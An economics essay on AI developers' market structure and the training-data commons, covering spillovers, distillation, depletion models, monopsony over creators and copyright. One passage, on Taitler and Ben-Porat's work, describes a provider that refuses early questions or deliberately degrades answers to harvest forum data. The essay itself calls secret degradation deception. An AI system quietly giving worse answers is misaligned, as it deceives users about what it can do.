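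Without spillovers the result reverses, and rivals do roughly twice as much research as a monopoly or a joint laboratory. An erratum to the same article (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990) corrected an error that had obscured this. Rivals do more research than a monopoly when the spillover is below about 0.41, and more than a joint laboratory when it is below 0.5. The erratum adds that generic research, done before anyone has a product in mind, tends to spill over most. This suggests that spillovers from an encyclopaedia, a very generic input, are large.

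A joint fund for open sites would follow the same logic. AI developers would agree on a budget for volunteer projects and keep competing for users. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect firms to enter such agreements without subsidies, because each earns more. Their model, though, has only two identical firms and no firm outside the agreement.

Unequal firms find it harder to agree, as the 60-20-20 market shows. Together the three developers would do best by spending 100 million, which would be worth 200 million to them. If they split the bill by market share, the large firm would pay 60 million and net 60 million, up from 36 million. But each small firm would pay 20 million for a benefit of 40 million, netting 20 million, when it could net 24 million by letting the large firm pay. The small firms would join only if each paid less than 16 million, leaving the large firm with more than 68% of the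 bill. A bargain that benefits all three is possible, but the large firm has to subsidise the others.

Developers that didn't pay into a shared fund for upkeep would still benefit from it, and the more developers there are, the more tempting it is to stay out. A fund would also bring together the main buyers of content, who might then agree to hold down payments to creators.

### From shared sites to exclusive data

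Rivalry affects what developers spend money on as well as how much they spend. In the upkeep example, each of the four equal developers stops paying for open sites at the point where another dollar would be worth four dollars to the industry but only one dollar to the firm. Suppose a dollar spent on an exclusive licence, which gives one buyer sole use of some content, would bring the firm $1.50, including $1.20 of profit taken from rivals. The firm buys the licence, although the industry as a whole gains 30 cents instead of four dollars.

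The same reasoning favours commissioned data, such as problems and model answers that experts write for one developer. The developer owns it outright and never has to publish it. Both forms pay people who make useful content, so stronger rivalry could easily raise total payments to contributors while volunteer sites get nothing.

Exclusivity also wastes part of the value of information, as Arrow described for research in general, because information that already exists costs almost nothing to share. He thought a firm would profit from basic research, which is useful mainly as an input to other research, only if it kept the results from its competitors, and that this would slow invention everywhere. The same waste occurs on a small scale when an archive that could train five models trains only one. The commons loses more when an expert who used to answer questions on a public forum starts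 answering them for a single developer.

A merger between AI developers would increase spending on open sites and make exclusive data less attractive. If two of the four equal firms merged, the shares would be 50, 25 and 25 percent, and spending on open sites in the example would rise from 6.25 million to 25 million. If an exclusive licence would have earned one of the firms 10 million, 4 million of it from its merger partner's customers, it would be worth only 6 million to the merged firm. Shapiro calls the share of the gain that comes from the partner the innovation diversion ratio, here 40%, and treats it as a tax that the merger places on new products. The merger would probably help the Wikimedia Foundation and hurt a newspaper with an archive to sell.

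### Distillation

A developer that trains a model on exclusive data loses some of that exclusivity, because anyone who can use the model can collect its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Much of what the first developer learned from paid experts or licensed archives then reaches a rival that paid for neither. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, and OpenAI made a similar complaint.

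*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a market with an established developer and a newcomer that buys answers from the established model at the normal price and trains on them. Buying more answers improves the newcomer's model, with diminishing returns, but its quality never matches the original's. Users differ in how much they care about quality, and each picks whichever model is the better deal for them.

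Suppose that users' concern for quality, s, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a user values a model of quality q at s × q. The established model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.5, so half of all users buy it. A newcomer then offers a distilled model with a quality of 0.6 at a price of 0.2. A quarter of users stay with the established model, and about 42% choose the distilled one. The share of users with a model rises from half to two-thirds, but the established developer's revenue from users halves. It recovers part of that loss from the fees the newcomer pays for the answers used to train the distilled model.

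The established developer still takes 60% of the revenue from users in this example. By the rule from the upkeep example, it would cut its spending on open sites from 100 million to 36 million, even if upkeep were worth as much as ever to the whole industry. It would also be less willing to buy exclusive data, because some of the benefit now goes to a competitor. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's terms, distillation raises the spillover from exclusive data, which was supposed to have none.

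Sen and colleagues examine two defences against distillation. If the established developer can detect distillation, a large enough finite penalty will always deter it, but the developer can then return to charging monopoly prices, which may leave users worse off. If the developer cannot detect distillation reliably, it can release a smaller, cheaper model distilled from its own, which may drive the newcomer out or lead it to distil less. This second defence keeps prices lower for users. For contributors, a penalty looks more promising, since a developer that keeps the benefit of its data has more reason to pay for that data.

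Distillation probably reduces the return on some kinds of payment more than others. A rival can extract years of expert answers from a finished model and use them for as long as the subject stays the same. Copying is less useful for news, because yesterday's answers don't cover what happened this morning. A licence to look up fresh pages should therefore hold its value better than a licence to train on an archive.

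### How strong the case for monopoly is

In the upkeep example, a monopolist spends four times as much as two equal firms combined and sixteen times as much as four. Part of that gap comes from assuming that better data is worth the same to the industry whatever its structure. A monopolist's customers have no other supplier, so few leave when its model becomes outdated. If this halved the value of upkeep, to 10√X, the monopolist would spend 25 million, the same as two equal firms. At a quarter of the original value, it would spend 6.25 million, the same as four.

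Nobody has measured how far the value would fall for AI developers, but the general evidence on protected firms is discouraging. Shapiro's review of case studies from many industries finds that firms insulated from competition are rarely at the cutting edge and can be very inefficient. Baker's *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (2007) quotes the economist Massimo Motta's view that the literature's one robust conclusion is that monopoly does worse than competitive market structures. These findings concern efficiency and new products, where a firm usually keeps much of the benefit, so they are weaker evidence against a monopolist's funding of open sites than against its other investments.

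The leader must also expect to stay in the lead. Better text today improves models trained a year or two from now, so the return depends on the firm's share at that time. In the example, ChatGPT's share of website visits in February 2025 would have justified spending 59 million, but its smaller share in May 2026 would have justified only 29 million. A leader that foresaw the fall would have budgeted 29 million from the start. A secure leader would spend more, but it would also feel the least pressure to improve.

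Even a secure monopolist with every incentive to improve would spend too little, because it ignores benefits to people who aren't its customers, such as students, journalists and programmers who use open sites directly. If upkeep were worth another 20√X to them, the best level of spending would be 400 million, but the monopolist would still stop at 100 million, as would a joint fund that included every AI developer. A monopolist also would not necessarily pass the money on to contributors, since it might obtain the same content at low prices.

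Arrow concluded that even under competition, an inventor's reward never exceeds the benefit to society and often falls short of it. He thought governments or other bodies that don't depend on profit would have to fund some research to reach the best level, as they already did for universities. Such funding wouldn't depend on how many AI developers there are. Arrow saw no precise way to set the amount and suggested raising or lowering it according to the returns on earlier research. That is difficult for an encyclopaedia, because most of the benefit to its readers never appears in anyone's accounts.

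## Theory of how many firms best share a depletable resource

AI developers can deplete the commons as well as underfund it. When an AI answer replaces a visit to a source, the source loses a reader and sometimes a question that someone would have answered in public. Economists have studied firms that draw on a shared, shrinking resource since at least the 1950s, mostly in fisheries and oil fields. They have also asked how many firms should share such a resource, and have rarely concluded that a single firm is best.

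### The sole owner of a fishery

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that the open sea is overfished because its fish yield no rent, meaning no surplus above the cost of catching them. As an invented example, suppose that each of V boats catches 100 − V tonnes a season once the fish stock has adjusted to the size of the fleet, and that running a boat costs the value of 20 tonnes of fish. If anyone may fish, new boats arrive as long as each catches more than 20 tonnes, so the fleet grows to 80. Together they catch 1,600 tonnes, just enough to cover their costs. A single owner would run 40 boats, which would catch 2,400 tonnes because the stock would be larger. After costs worth 800 tonnes, the owner would have a surplus of 1,600.

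Gordon wrote fourteen years before Hardin described the overgrazed pasture. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's account conceptually flawed because it blamed free choice in a crowded world, while Gordon and later economists blamed missing property rights.

A year after Gordon, Scott (1955), in *The Fishery*, added that sole ownership protects the fish only if the owner also counts the catch in later years. NAAFE's *Tribute to Anthony Scott* (2005), a speech by one of Scott's co-authors to an association of fisheries economists, explains that an owner who cares only about this season ends up with the same result as open access. In the example, such an owner would take the stock as given, see that each extra boat catches fish worth more than the boat costs, and also end up with 80 boats.

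Cornes and Sandler (1983), in *On commons and tragedies*, analysed the cases between one owner and open access. Welzel (1992), in *Oligopolistic tragedies*, sets out their model, in which each firm's share of the catch equals its share of the fleet. A firm that adds a boat lowers every boat's catch a little but counts only the loss to its own boats. In the example, N equal firms would run 80N/(N + 1) boats in total, which is 40 for one firm, about 53 for two and 64 for four. In this model, fewer firms are always better.

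Welzel adds that firms restrain themselves more if they own parts of each other, because each firm then bears part of the damage it does to the others. If every firm held an equal stake in every firm, including itself, they would choose 40 boats in total. Some AI developers own stakes in others (Google has invested in Anthropic, for instance), but these stakes are far from equal.

The case for a sole owner also depends on the assumption that the price of fish stays the same however much the firms sell. Welzel points out that this assumption hides the harm a monopolist does by raising prices. *A Free Lunch in the Commons* (Kotchen and Salant, 2009) likewise treats sole ownership as efficient only where the owner cannot affect the price.

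### When market power offsets overuse

In 1986 Cornes and Sandler, with Charles Mason, let the price depend on how much the firms sell. A few firms sell too little, because each holds back to keep the price up, while many firms deplete the resource. With some number in between, the two effects can cancel out. Croutzet and Lasserre (2017), in *Optimal completeness of property rights on renewable resources*, trace the idea to the economist Harold Hotelling in 1931.

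A simple model shows how this could work for AI answers. Let Q be the number of answers that N equal developers sell, and let a − Q be the price, so that selling more answers lowers it. An answer costs c to produce. It also costs the developers d in lost future quality, because it takes a visit from a site they train on, and this loss falls equally on all N. A developer that sells q answers earns

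(a − Q − c)q − dQ/N.

One more answer brings in a − Q − c, lowers the price of the q answers the developer already sells, and costs it d/N in depletion. The developer therefore stops when a − Q − c − q − d/N = 0. Since q is Q/N, total sales are

Q = (N(a − c) − d)/(N + 1).

The quantity of answers that is best for everyone together is Q = a − c − d, where the price just covers production and all of the depletion. Developers together sell this quantity when N = (a − c)/d. The table uses a − c = 12 and d = 3, so the best number of answers is 9. The last column adds the gains of customers and developers and subtracts depletion.

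| Developers | Answers sold | Price above production cost | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 39.2 |
| Unlimited | 12 | 0 | 36 |

With these numbers, four developers are best. A monopolist always sells half the best number of answers, which here is a worse outcome than unlimited competition. Monopoly is better only if d is above 4, a third of a − c. The formula gives one firm as the best number only when d is as large as a − c, and then the best number of answers is zero.

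The market in chatbot websites is about as concentrated as a market with two and a half equal firms. That would be the right number if d were 40% of a − c. Nobody has estimated d for AI answers, so we can't use the model to tell whether the market is too concentrated or not concentrated enough.

In the example, the developers hold back sales mostly to keep the price up, and only a little to preserve the sources. Four developers that ignored depletion would sell 9.6 answers instead of 9. *Social Welfare in a Common Property Oligopoly* (Karp, 1992) found something similar for a resource that does not renew itself. When firms share such a stock, concern about depletion never raises their total sales, and it lowers them by at most as much as removing one rival would.

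The example also assumes that developers choose how many answers to sell. If they undercut each other on price instead, two developers are enough to cause overuse. Neither gains by holding back, because the other would serve its customers and do the same damage, so the price falls to c and they sell 12 answers. *On the Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons* (Dragone, Lambertini and colleagues, 2012) compares the two kinds of competition in a model with both a natural resource and pollution. When firms set prices, the number of firms that maximizes industry profit is always smaller than the number that is best for society. When firms set quantities, it can be smaller or larger. Competition among AI developers has features of both, since free chatbots look like a price war but scarce computing capacity limits how many answers a developer can supply.

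### Why no fixed number stays right

The best number of firms can also change as the resource shrinks. Mason and Polasky (1997), in *The Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons*, accounted for both crowding now and smaller stocks later. They found that the best number typically changes over time, so no fixed number of firms gives the ideal result, and that a single firm is best only in special circumstances. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly may also learn to hold back together, which would raise the best number. Mason and Phillips (1997) studied this possibility in laboratory markets in *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons through Cooperation*.

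Rennes School of Business' *Too Many or Too Few?*, a summary of later research, explains that more firms are better while the resource is plentiful, because high prices then do more harm than depletion. Once it is scarce, depletion matters more and fewer firms are better. The research itself, *Too many or too few?* by Colombo, Labrecciosa and Simon (2023), identifies the exception for resources such as oil. The best number of firms stays constant if and only if, as the stock falls, two quantities change in the same proportion: the margin between price and cost, and the gap between the value to society and the value to one firm of a unit left in the ground. This can happen when a scarcer resource costs more to extract.

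If the training-data commons follows the general pattern, the case for concentration was weak in 2022, when the sites were full of recent material, and grows stronger as they decline. But competition authorities can hardly merge and split AI developers every few years as conditions change. Colombo and colleagues propose that a regulator charge each firm a fee for access to the resource. Fewer firms enter when the fee is higher, so the regulator can reach the right number without choosing the firms. Their calculation doesn't include conservation as a goal in itself or address who should receive the income. For training data, this income might matter more than the number of firms, because a regulator could pass it on to the sites.

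Croutzet and Lasserre take the number of firms as given and ask how strong property rights over the resource should be. They find that the fewer the firms, the weaker the rights should be, because market power already limits use and complete rights would reduce it too far. In their model the rights belong to the firms that fish, whereas copyright belongs to creators. But a monopolist that already sells too few AI answers would also sell even fewer if it had to pay for each page it used. Such payments could still be worthwhile because, unlike a fish stock, the supply of writing may grow when writers are paid.

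### One AI provider and one forum

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model a single AI provider and a forum like Stack Overflow. In each period, people choose between the two based on how useful each was in the previous period. The AI system becomes less useful as time passes since its last training, and the forum becomes less useful as people leave. Training costs money, so the provider decides when it is worth doing.

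In one example, the forum is worth 1 per period if everyone uses it. The AI system is worth 3 when new and loses half its value each period without training. Everyone starts by using the AI system. If the provider never retrains it, users get 3 in the first period and 1.4 in the second, but only about 0.4 in the fourth, when the AI system is out of date and most people have left the forum. From the seventh period, users' cumulative total is lower than if they had only had the forum. After 20 periods they have received about 12, compared with 20 from the forum alone.

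In the example, a provider maximizing revenue would instead train in seven of the 20 periods, which leaves users better off than with the forum alone. But Taitler and Ben-Porat show that with other numbers, the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off than if the AI system had never existed. The clearest case is a forum that is worth nothing when empty. Once everybody has left, even a badly outdated AI system is the better choice, so nobody goes back, and the provider never needs to train again. Taitler and Ben-Porat compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can make journeys longer.

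A second provider would probably help users in this model, because it could train more often and take the first one's customers. However, retraining in the model fully restores the AI system no matter how few people still use the forum, so the model leaves out the kind of depletion that matters most for training data.

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, consider a new topic, such as a newly released software package, that the AI system initially knows nothing about. The system learns only from the questions that people take to a forum. If the provider declines to answer some of the early questions, more people use the forum. Each refusal therefore gives the system more training data and more users in all later periods in which it answers, though the provider's total revenue can still fall.

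In their ten-period example, a provider that answers nothing for the first four periods earns about 5% more than one that always answers, and users are about 8% better off. This result relies on revenue growing with the square of the share of people who use the AI system, as it might if a large user base attracted extra investment. If revenue were simply proportional to that share, the provider would earn about 15% less by staying silent for those four periods, so even a monopolist doesn't always gain from withholding answers.

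Taitler and Ben-Porat count several behaviours as refusal, from admitting that the system has too little data to deliberately giving a worse answer. A developer that secretly degraded its answers would be deceiving its users. Telling users that the topic is new and linking to the forum would have the same effect on the supply of data without deceiving them.

### What happens when a rival answers everything

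Taitler and Ben-Porat call the assumption of a single provider unrealistic. They write that when there are several providers, people turned away by one may go to another instead of the forum. Perhaps no provider will then turn anyone away, even though all would benefit from the new data forum posts would provide.

Extending their example to two providers shows how strong this temptation is. Suppose the two are equally good and split AI users evenly, and users whom one refuses go to the other. The table gives each provider's revenue, scaled so that each earns 100 when both always answer.

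| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Both always answer | 100 | 100 |
| Both stay silent for four periods | 105 | 105 |
| Only A stays silent | 85 | 146 |

When only A stays silent, B serves everyone for four periods, so the forum gains no questions and A gains no data. The two then compete on equal terms. Each provider earns more by answering, whatever the other does, so both answer and neither gets the 5%. If some of the people A refused went to the forum instead of to B, A would recover part of its loss, but B would benefit just as much from the extra data.

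The two could agree to send early questions to the forum, but they would have to trust each other not to cheat, and an agreement between rivals to withhold a service would probably draw the attention of competition authorities. Fono and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the AI developer itself pass its unresolved questions to the forum, so no user has to go without an answer.

Economic models that combine several AI providers with a shrinking supply of human content are hard to find. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) has several providers, but it studies which models they offer and how a newcomer should train one to win customers. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), people choose between doing a piece of work themselves, leaving it undone and giving it to AI. As more people use AI, its work gets worse because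 of model collapse, the decline in models trained on model-made data. In this model, the damage depends on the total use of AI, whoever supplies it, so concentration protects quality only if it reduces use, as a monopolist does in the fishery models.

### What restraint would do for creators

A developer protecting its sources would sell fewer answers or charge more for them. Creators would regain some readers but receive no money. In the earlier example with four developers, customers pay 3 above production cost for each answer. This equals the cost of depletion, but the developers keep the money. In a market with very many developers, a levy of 3 on each answer would lead to the same nine answers and raise 27, which a government could spend on the sites.

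Welzel's analysis of resources that cross borders suggests why a government might hesitate to tax its own firm's use of them. The tax reduces total use, but the foreign firm expands and takes some of the business. Each government does better by subsidising its own firm, and when all of them do so, the resource is depleted more than if none had intervened. Governments that want a national AI champion have the same incentive to subsidise.

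Restraint, like spending on upkeep, is profitable only for a firm that expects to remain dominant. Sinn (1984) studied oil that seeps between neighbouring firms' fields, so that one firm may pump out what another leaves in the ground, and found strong incentives for the firms to merge. Croutzet and Lasserre cite work by Christopher Costello and Daniel Kaffine on temporary rights to harvest a resource, in which the holder conserves as it should only if the right lasts for some minimum time. That minimum is shorter when renewal is likely and the resource grows back fast. An AI developer has no such right. Its lead may last only a year, and a rival may divert the readers it leaves alone. A developer under pressure to show quick growth has even less reason to hold back.

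Google comes closest to being the sole owner of readers' access to websites, yet it introduced AI Overviews, which reduce clicks on outside sites. Google may have thought the damage to its sources would be small or slow compared with the risk of losing searches to ChatGPT.

Unlike catching fish, copying text also does not use it up. The damage comes only from answers that replace visits, and its size varies by subject. An AI answer to a programming question may well replace a forum post, but an AI translation of a letter replaces nothing that anyone would have published. A developer can also reduce the damage without selling fewer answers, by designing its product so that readers go on to its sources. If that cut d from 3 to 1 in the example, the best number of developers would rise from four to twelve.

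Developers can also replace some of what the commons loses. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models an AI provider that can either buy data from a publisher it competes with or hire experts to produce new data. The easier it is to hire experts, the less the provider loses when the publisher goes into decline, and the weaker its reason for restraint. Suppose the developers in the example could hire experts to replace everything they lost, and so ignored depletion, while readers of the declining sites still bore the full loss. The best number of developers would then fall from four to three, because only market power would limit use.

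## Theory of AI developers' power as buyers of content

A developer that gains from better data still has no reason to pay more than it must. If it is the only buyer, a monopsonist, economists expect it to pay too little and get too little work in return. In recent models of the training-data market, this shortfall affects some creators much more than others, and extra buyers seem to help less than they would in the market for wheat or labour.

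### What a single buyer pays

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, study a developer that buys content to learn the best answers to its users' questions. Each creator supplies a signal, an estimate of the right answer with some error in it:

signal = X + ε + βη

X is the right answer. The creator's own error, ε, shrinks with effort, such as careful fact-checking. The error η comes from a trend or bias that creators share, and β measures how closely a creator follows it, with 0 meaning not at all. The developer combines all the signals and earns revenue equal to the precision of the result (one divided by the variance of its error).

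A creator who puts in effort h bears a cost of ch²/2, so each unit of effort costs more than the last. The developer sets a price p per unit, and the creator adds effort until the cost of another unit equals p, which happens at h = p/c. To get an effort of h, the developer must therefore pay ch for every unit, or ch² in total, which is twice the creator's cost. A planner who cared about both sides equally would count only the creator's cost.

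With one original creator (β = 0) and c = 1, an effort of h is worth h to the developer. The planner maximizes h − h²/2 and chooses an effort of 1. The developer maximizes h − h² and chooses an effort of 0.5.

| Price per unit | Effort | Creator's gain | Developer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (developer's choice) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
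| 1 (best total) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The developer offers no more than 0.5 because it would also have to pay a higher price for the effort it already gets. A quarter of the possible benefit is lost, and the creator earns a quarter of what they would at the best price. The developer earns nothing at that best price, so it would have little reason to buy if a law simply imposed it.

Dai and colleagues assume that a developer can observe creators' effort and pay for it. They defend this assumption by pointing to tests for code, scoring rubrics and verified credentials. It is much more realistic for commissioned data than for a novel or a newspaper archive. Creators in the model also earn income only from developers, so the results apply only to the part of creators' work that depends on developers' money.

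### The originality penalty

Suppose 100 conventional creators with a β of 1 join the original one, and the shared error has variance 1. If H is the conventional creators' total effort, their work adds H/(1 + H) to precision, which is always less than 1. Another unit of their effort is worth 1/(1 + H)². The planner sets this value equal to the unit's cost, h, and the developer sets it equal to 2h.

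| | Best effort | Effort under a single buyer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original creator | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Each conventional creator | 0.04 | 0.0305 | 76% |

As the number of conventional creators grows without limit, their ratio rises toward 1/∛2, or about 79%, while the original creator's stays at 50%. Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty.

Conventional work resembles many reports of the same news event. The first report is valuable and the rest add little, so even a social planner wants little effort from each reporter. A developer that cut back much further would start to lose the first report. Original work doesn't overlap with other work, so the developer can buy less of it without that risk, and buying less lowers the price it pays for every unit.

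The developer still pays the original creator far more than the others, 0.5 per unit of effort against about 0.03. The penalty is that the original creator's effort falls further below the best level. In the example, total precision falls from 1.80 to 1.25, and the original creator's reduced effort causes 0.50 of that 0.55 loss. If the shared error is a common prejudice, the developer cuts back most on the work least affected by it.

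In this model, work is original only if its errors are independent of everyone else's, so writing that is merely unusual is not covered. The model also assumes that original and conventional work cost the same to produce. If original work cost more, the best level of effort would be lower, but a single buyer would still elicit only half of it.

### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues also model the market over time. Old data loses its value, so the developer must keep buying. Conventional creators rely more on AI tools as the tools improve, which increases their shared error. The developer pays everyone the same price because it cannot easily check how original a work is before buying it. Bulk licences often work this way. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) notes that they bundle valuable technical documentation and commodity news at one rate.

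As conventional work accumulates, more of it adds almost no value. Suppose one seller in ten is original and a unit of original effort is worth 1. Ten units, one from each seller, are then worth about 1 in total, and the developer loses money at any price above 0.1 per unit. Original creators leave if they can earn more elsewhere. Normally their scarcity would raise the price and bring them back, but here a higher price attracts conventional sellers faster than original ones, because AI has made conventional work easier to produce.

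Once the original creators have left, the model cannot improve past a ceiling, no matter how much conventional data the developer buys. With the numbers used above, the ceiling is a precision of 1 if creators ignore AI. It falls to about 0.62 if the variance of the shared error also grows one for one with the model's precision. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision, because a good model worsens the data for its successors. Unlike in experiments on model collapse, the decline happens even though the developer keeps buying new human work.

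The result depends heavily on the developer paying all creators the same price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer able to set a separate price for each type of creator could keep the original ones. Developers that commission answers from vetted experts can come close to this, so the curse is a bigger threat to archives licensed in bulk.

The model also assumes a short-sighted developer that maximizes today's profit and cannot commit to long-term subsidies. The main justification is that new technology may soon displace the developer. Dai and colleagues add that rivalry between two developers could also make them short-sighted. If customers find it hard to switch, each developer focuses too much on near-term profit, because customers it wins today are hard for its rival to win back. This counts against rivalry, since a secure monopolist could better afford to support original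 creators for the sake of later models. However, the paper makes this argument only in a footnote and does not work out how a patient monopolist would behave.

### Several buyers for the same work

Competition between buyers helps sellers most when only one buyer can have the thing for sale. Two publishers cannot both publish the same manuscript, so a merger between publishers can lower authors' advances. Similarly, an expert cannot spend the same hour answering questions for two AI developers. In the one-creator example, if only one of two equal developers could have the work, they would bid the price up to 1, and the creator would put in the best level of effort.

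Text already on the web is different, because one developer's copy does not prevent another's. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* observes that there is "no slot to auction". Ichihashi (2021), in *Competing data intermediaries*, shows how much this can weaken competition in a model of firms that collect and resell people's personal data.

Suppose a person's data is worth 100 to the final customer, and its use costs the person 10. One firm offers 10 and resells the data for 100. A second firm could offer 11, but the person would then sell to both, the two firms would undercut each other, and the resale price would fall to zero. The second firm foresees this and stays out, so the first keeps a profit of 90. If firms can insist on exclusivity, the person can accept only one offer, and bidding drives the payment up to 100. Ichihashi points out that exclusive offers are hard to enforce when firms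 cannot tell whose data their rivals hold.

If customers see models trained on the same archive as interchangeable, a licence to that archive gives a developer no advantage over rivals that also have one. The effect is much the same as if the developers resold the text, which they do not normally do.

Non-exclusive licences also bring back the free-riding problem of paying for upkeep. To extend the one-creator example to several developers, suppose that each unit of effort the creator puts into better content is worth 1 to all developers together, and that each of n equal developers receives 1/n of that value. Each developer offers the creator a price for a non-exclusive licence, but it offers less because it also benefits from the effort that its rivals' payments bring about. The prices add up to 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one developer, 0.33 for two and 0.2 for four.

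The outcome changes if each new developer brings in customers that the others would not have reached. Each developer then values the content at 1 per unit, and total payments with n developers are n/(n + 1), or 0.67 for two developers and 0.8 for four. More buyers therefore raise creators' pay if they make the market for AI larger, but not if they only divide it. Creators could also refuse to license to developers who offer too little, but this would help those who are hard to replace, and most are not.

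### When developers can take content without paying

If developers can access published work and may lawfully copy it for training, they don't need to bid for it, as with Wikipedia, and the price is zero whether there is one developer or fifty. In Dai and colleagues' model, writers make no effort when the price is zero. Real writers also work for readers, wages and reputation, so they would not all stop, but developers' money would no longer support any of their work.

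Content producers can still be paid in two ways. A developer may commission work that does not exist yet, which Dai and colleagues say operates much like a property right. A site can also put new pages behind a paywall or a login. In both cases the seller can withhold the content, so the number of buyers can affect the price again.

American courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use but that its use of pirated copies was not. Another judge of the same court found Meta's use of pirated books fair, but said that better evidence from the writers who sued might have changed the outcome.

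Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asks which rule works best when developers and creators cannot negotiate. Training sets can contain hundreds of thousands of books, so individual deals are expensive, and it is hard to tell how much one book improved a model. Look-up is different because the system can identify the pages it uses. Gans finds elsewhere that copyright protection can be desirable when the two sides can negotiate, especially if they reach a deal before training begins.

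In the model, full copyright makes the developer avoid protected content altogether, because it cannot get licences and fears large damages. Without copyright it trains on everything, but its users can then get some of the content from the AI instead of buying it. If they can do so with a probability of ρ, creators invest a fraction ρ less in quality. Having no copyright is better overall if

γ > ρ²/(2(1 − ρ)),

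where γ measures how much the content lowers the cost of training. If ρ is 0.5, this works out as a saving of about 3% in the developer's costs. If ρ is 0.2, a saving of about half a per cent is enough.

A third rule can do better than either. The developer may train on everything, and a creator who later suffers harm above some threshold can claim the lost profit. Gans finds that the best threshold is as low as the developer can afford. If the threshold is zero, creators invest as much as under full copyright and the developer still uses all the content. But courts would have to measure the harm, and a claimant might struggle to show where the AI's version came from.

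Damages depend on harm rather than bargaining, so a powerful buyer cannot push them down as it can a price. But Gans models a single developer, and a threshold for damages could work badly with several. If developers owed damages only for taking more than 10% of a creator's income, one that took 30% would have to pay, but five that each took 6% would not. Volunteers would gain nothing from this rule under any market structure, because they have no profits to lose.

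Gans attributes the problem to the cost of negotiating, while Dai and colleagues attribute it to the buyer's power. If negotiating costs are the main obstacle, a cheap, automatic licensing system would do much to solve the problem. But Dai and colleagues find that creators would be underpaid even if licensing cost nothing.

### When payment replaces sales

Many stock-photo sites now offer AI-generated images alongside the photographs that the AI trained on. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models such a platform with a stronger and a weaker creator. Each creator receives a share of her own sales and leaves if her income does not cover the cost of staying. A creator who leaves also withdraws her training data, which makes the AI worse.

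If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep the weaker of the two creators selling enough to stay, so it prices the creators' pictures well below the AI's. If it must share its AI revenue with creators, that income keeps her on the platform even when nobody buys her pictures. The platform can then raise the price of the creators' pictures, which moves more customers to the AI, and still keep both creators' data. The quality and price of the AI's pictures are the same in both cases.

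The table applies the paper's formulas to values from Luo and colleagues' illustrations, with creators receiving 30% of revenue. The gains are scaled so that the total without compensation is 100.

| | No compensation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy from the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
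| Weaker creator's gain | 0 | 13.7 |
| Stronger creator's gain | 5.3 | 15.7 |
| Platform's profit | 82.7 | 75.0 |
| Customers' gain | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 104.9 |

Both creators gain from compensation. Customers lose because creators' pictures cost about 78% more and the AI's pictures are priced at their full value to customers. The combined total for creators, customers and the platform still rises because the AI can match each customer's taste exactly. The platform loses here, but if creators' costs were high enough, protecting their sales would be expensive, and the platform would gain from compensation and pay it voluntarily.

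Compensation therefore protects creators' incomes but not their audiences. That may suit a photographer who works for the money, but it would not suit one who wants to be seen, because credit means little if nobody looks at the picture. Luo and colleagues leave open whether creators without buyers would go on producing new work.

The model applies best to a platform whose creators can take their data with them. If the platform had permanent rights to old pictures, or if creators could not remove their work from an AI already trained on it, the platform would have less reason to protect their sales. A developer that trains on the open web is in the same position with most websites, so it may neither pay them nor protect their traffic. The model also includes only one platform. If rivals drew away creators' customers anyway, a platform would probably gain less from protecting those sales.

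### Organising the sellers

Governments could respond to buyers' power by breaking up the largest developers, or by leaving them intact and helping creators to sell together. At the best level of effort, the work of the 100 conventional creators adds 0.8 to the model's precision, but removing any one creator lowers precision by only about 0.0016. If the developer paid each creator only for that difference, it would pay 0.16 in total for work worth 0.8. If the creators sold through an organisation that could withhold all their work, the organisation would bargain over the full 0.8.

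Most creators would have to join. If half withheld their work, the other half would still provide a benefit of about 0.67, so the developer would lose only a sixth.

Dai and colleagues propose a regulated intermediary that negotiates with the developer on creators' behalf and divides the money among them. It would use a two-part tariff, which combines a price per unit of effort with a fixed sum. In the one-creator example, the price would be 1, which brings about the best level of effort but leaves the developer with nothing. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the intermediary therefore returns a fixed sum of 0.25 to the developer, as much as the developer gained as a monopsonist. The creator also gains 0.25, up from 0.125 under monopsony.

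How the total gain is divided depends on bargaining power. If creators got less than a quarter of it, they would be worse off than under the monopsonist's price, even though the total is larger. If they could get more than half, the developer would do better by dealing with creators separately, and would agree to a joint deal only if it had no other way to get the work.

Existing collecting societies, such as ASCAP and BMI in American music, mainly save users from negotiating with every copyright owner. The proposed intermediary would also have to counter the developer's market power and reward originality, by paying creators according to what their work adds. Dai and colleagues assume that it knows how original each creator is, which they call a central difficulty. Prices would also be hard to set. An intermediary can start from what readers pay for similar work, but it would lose that reference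 if AI developers became the main customers.

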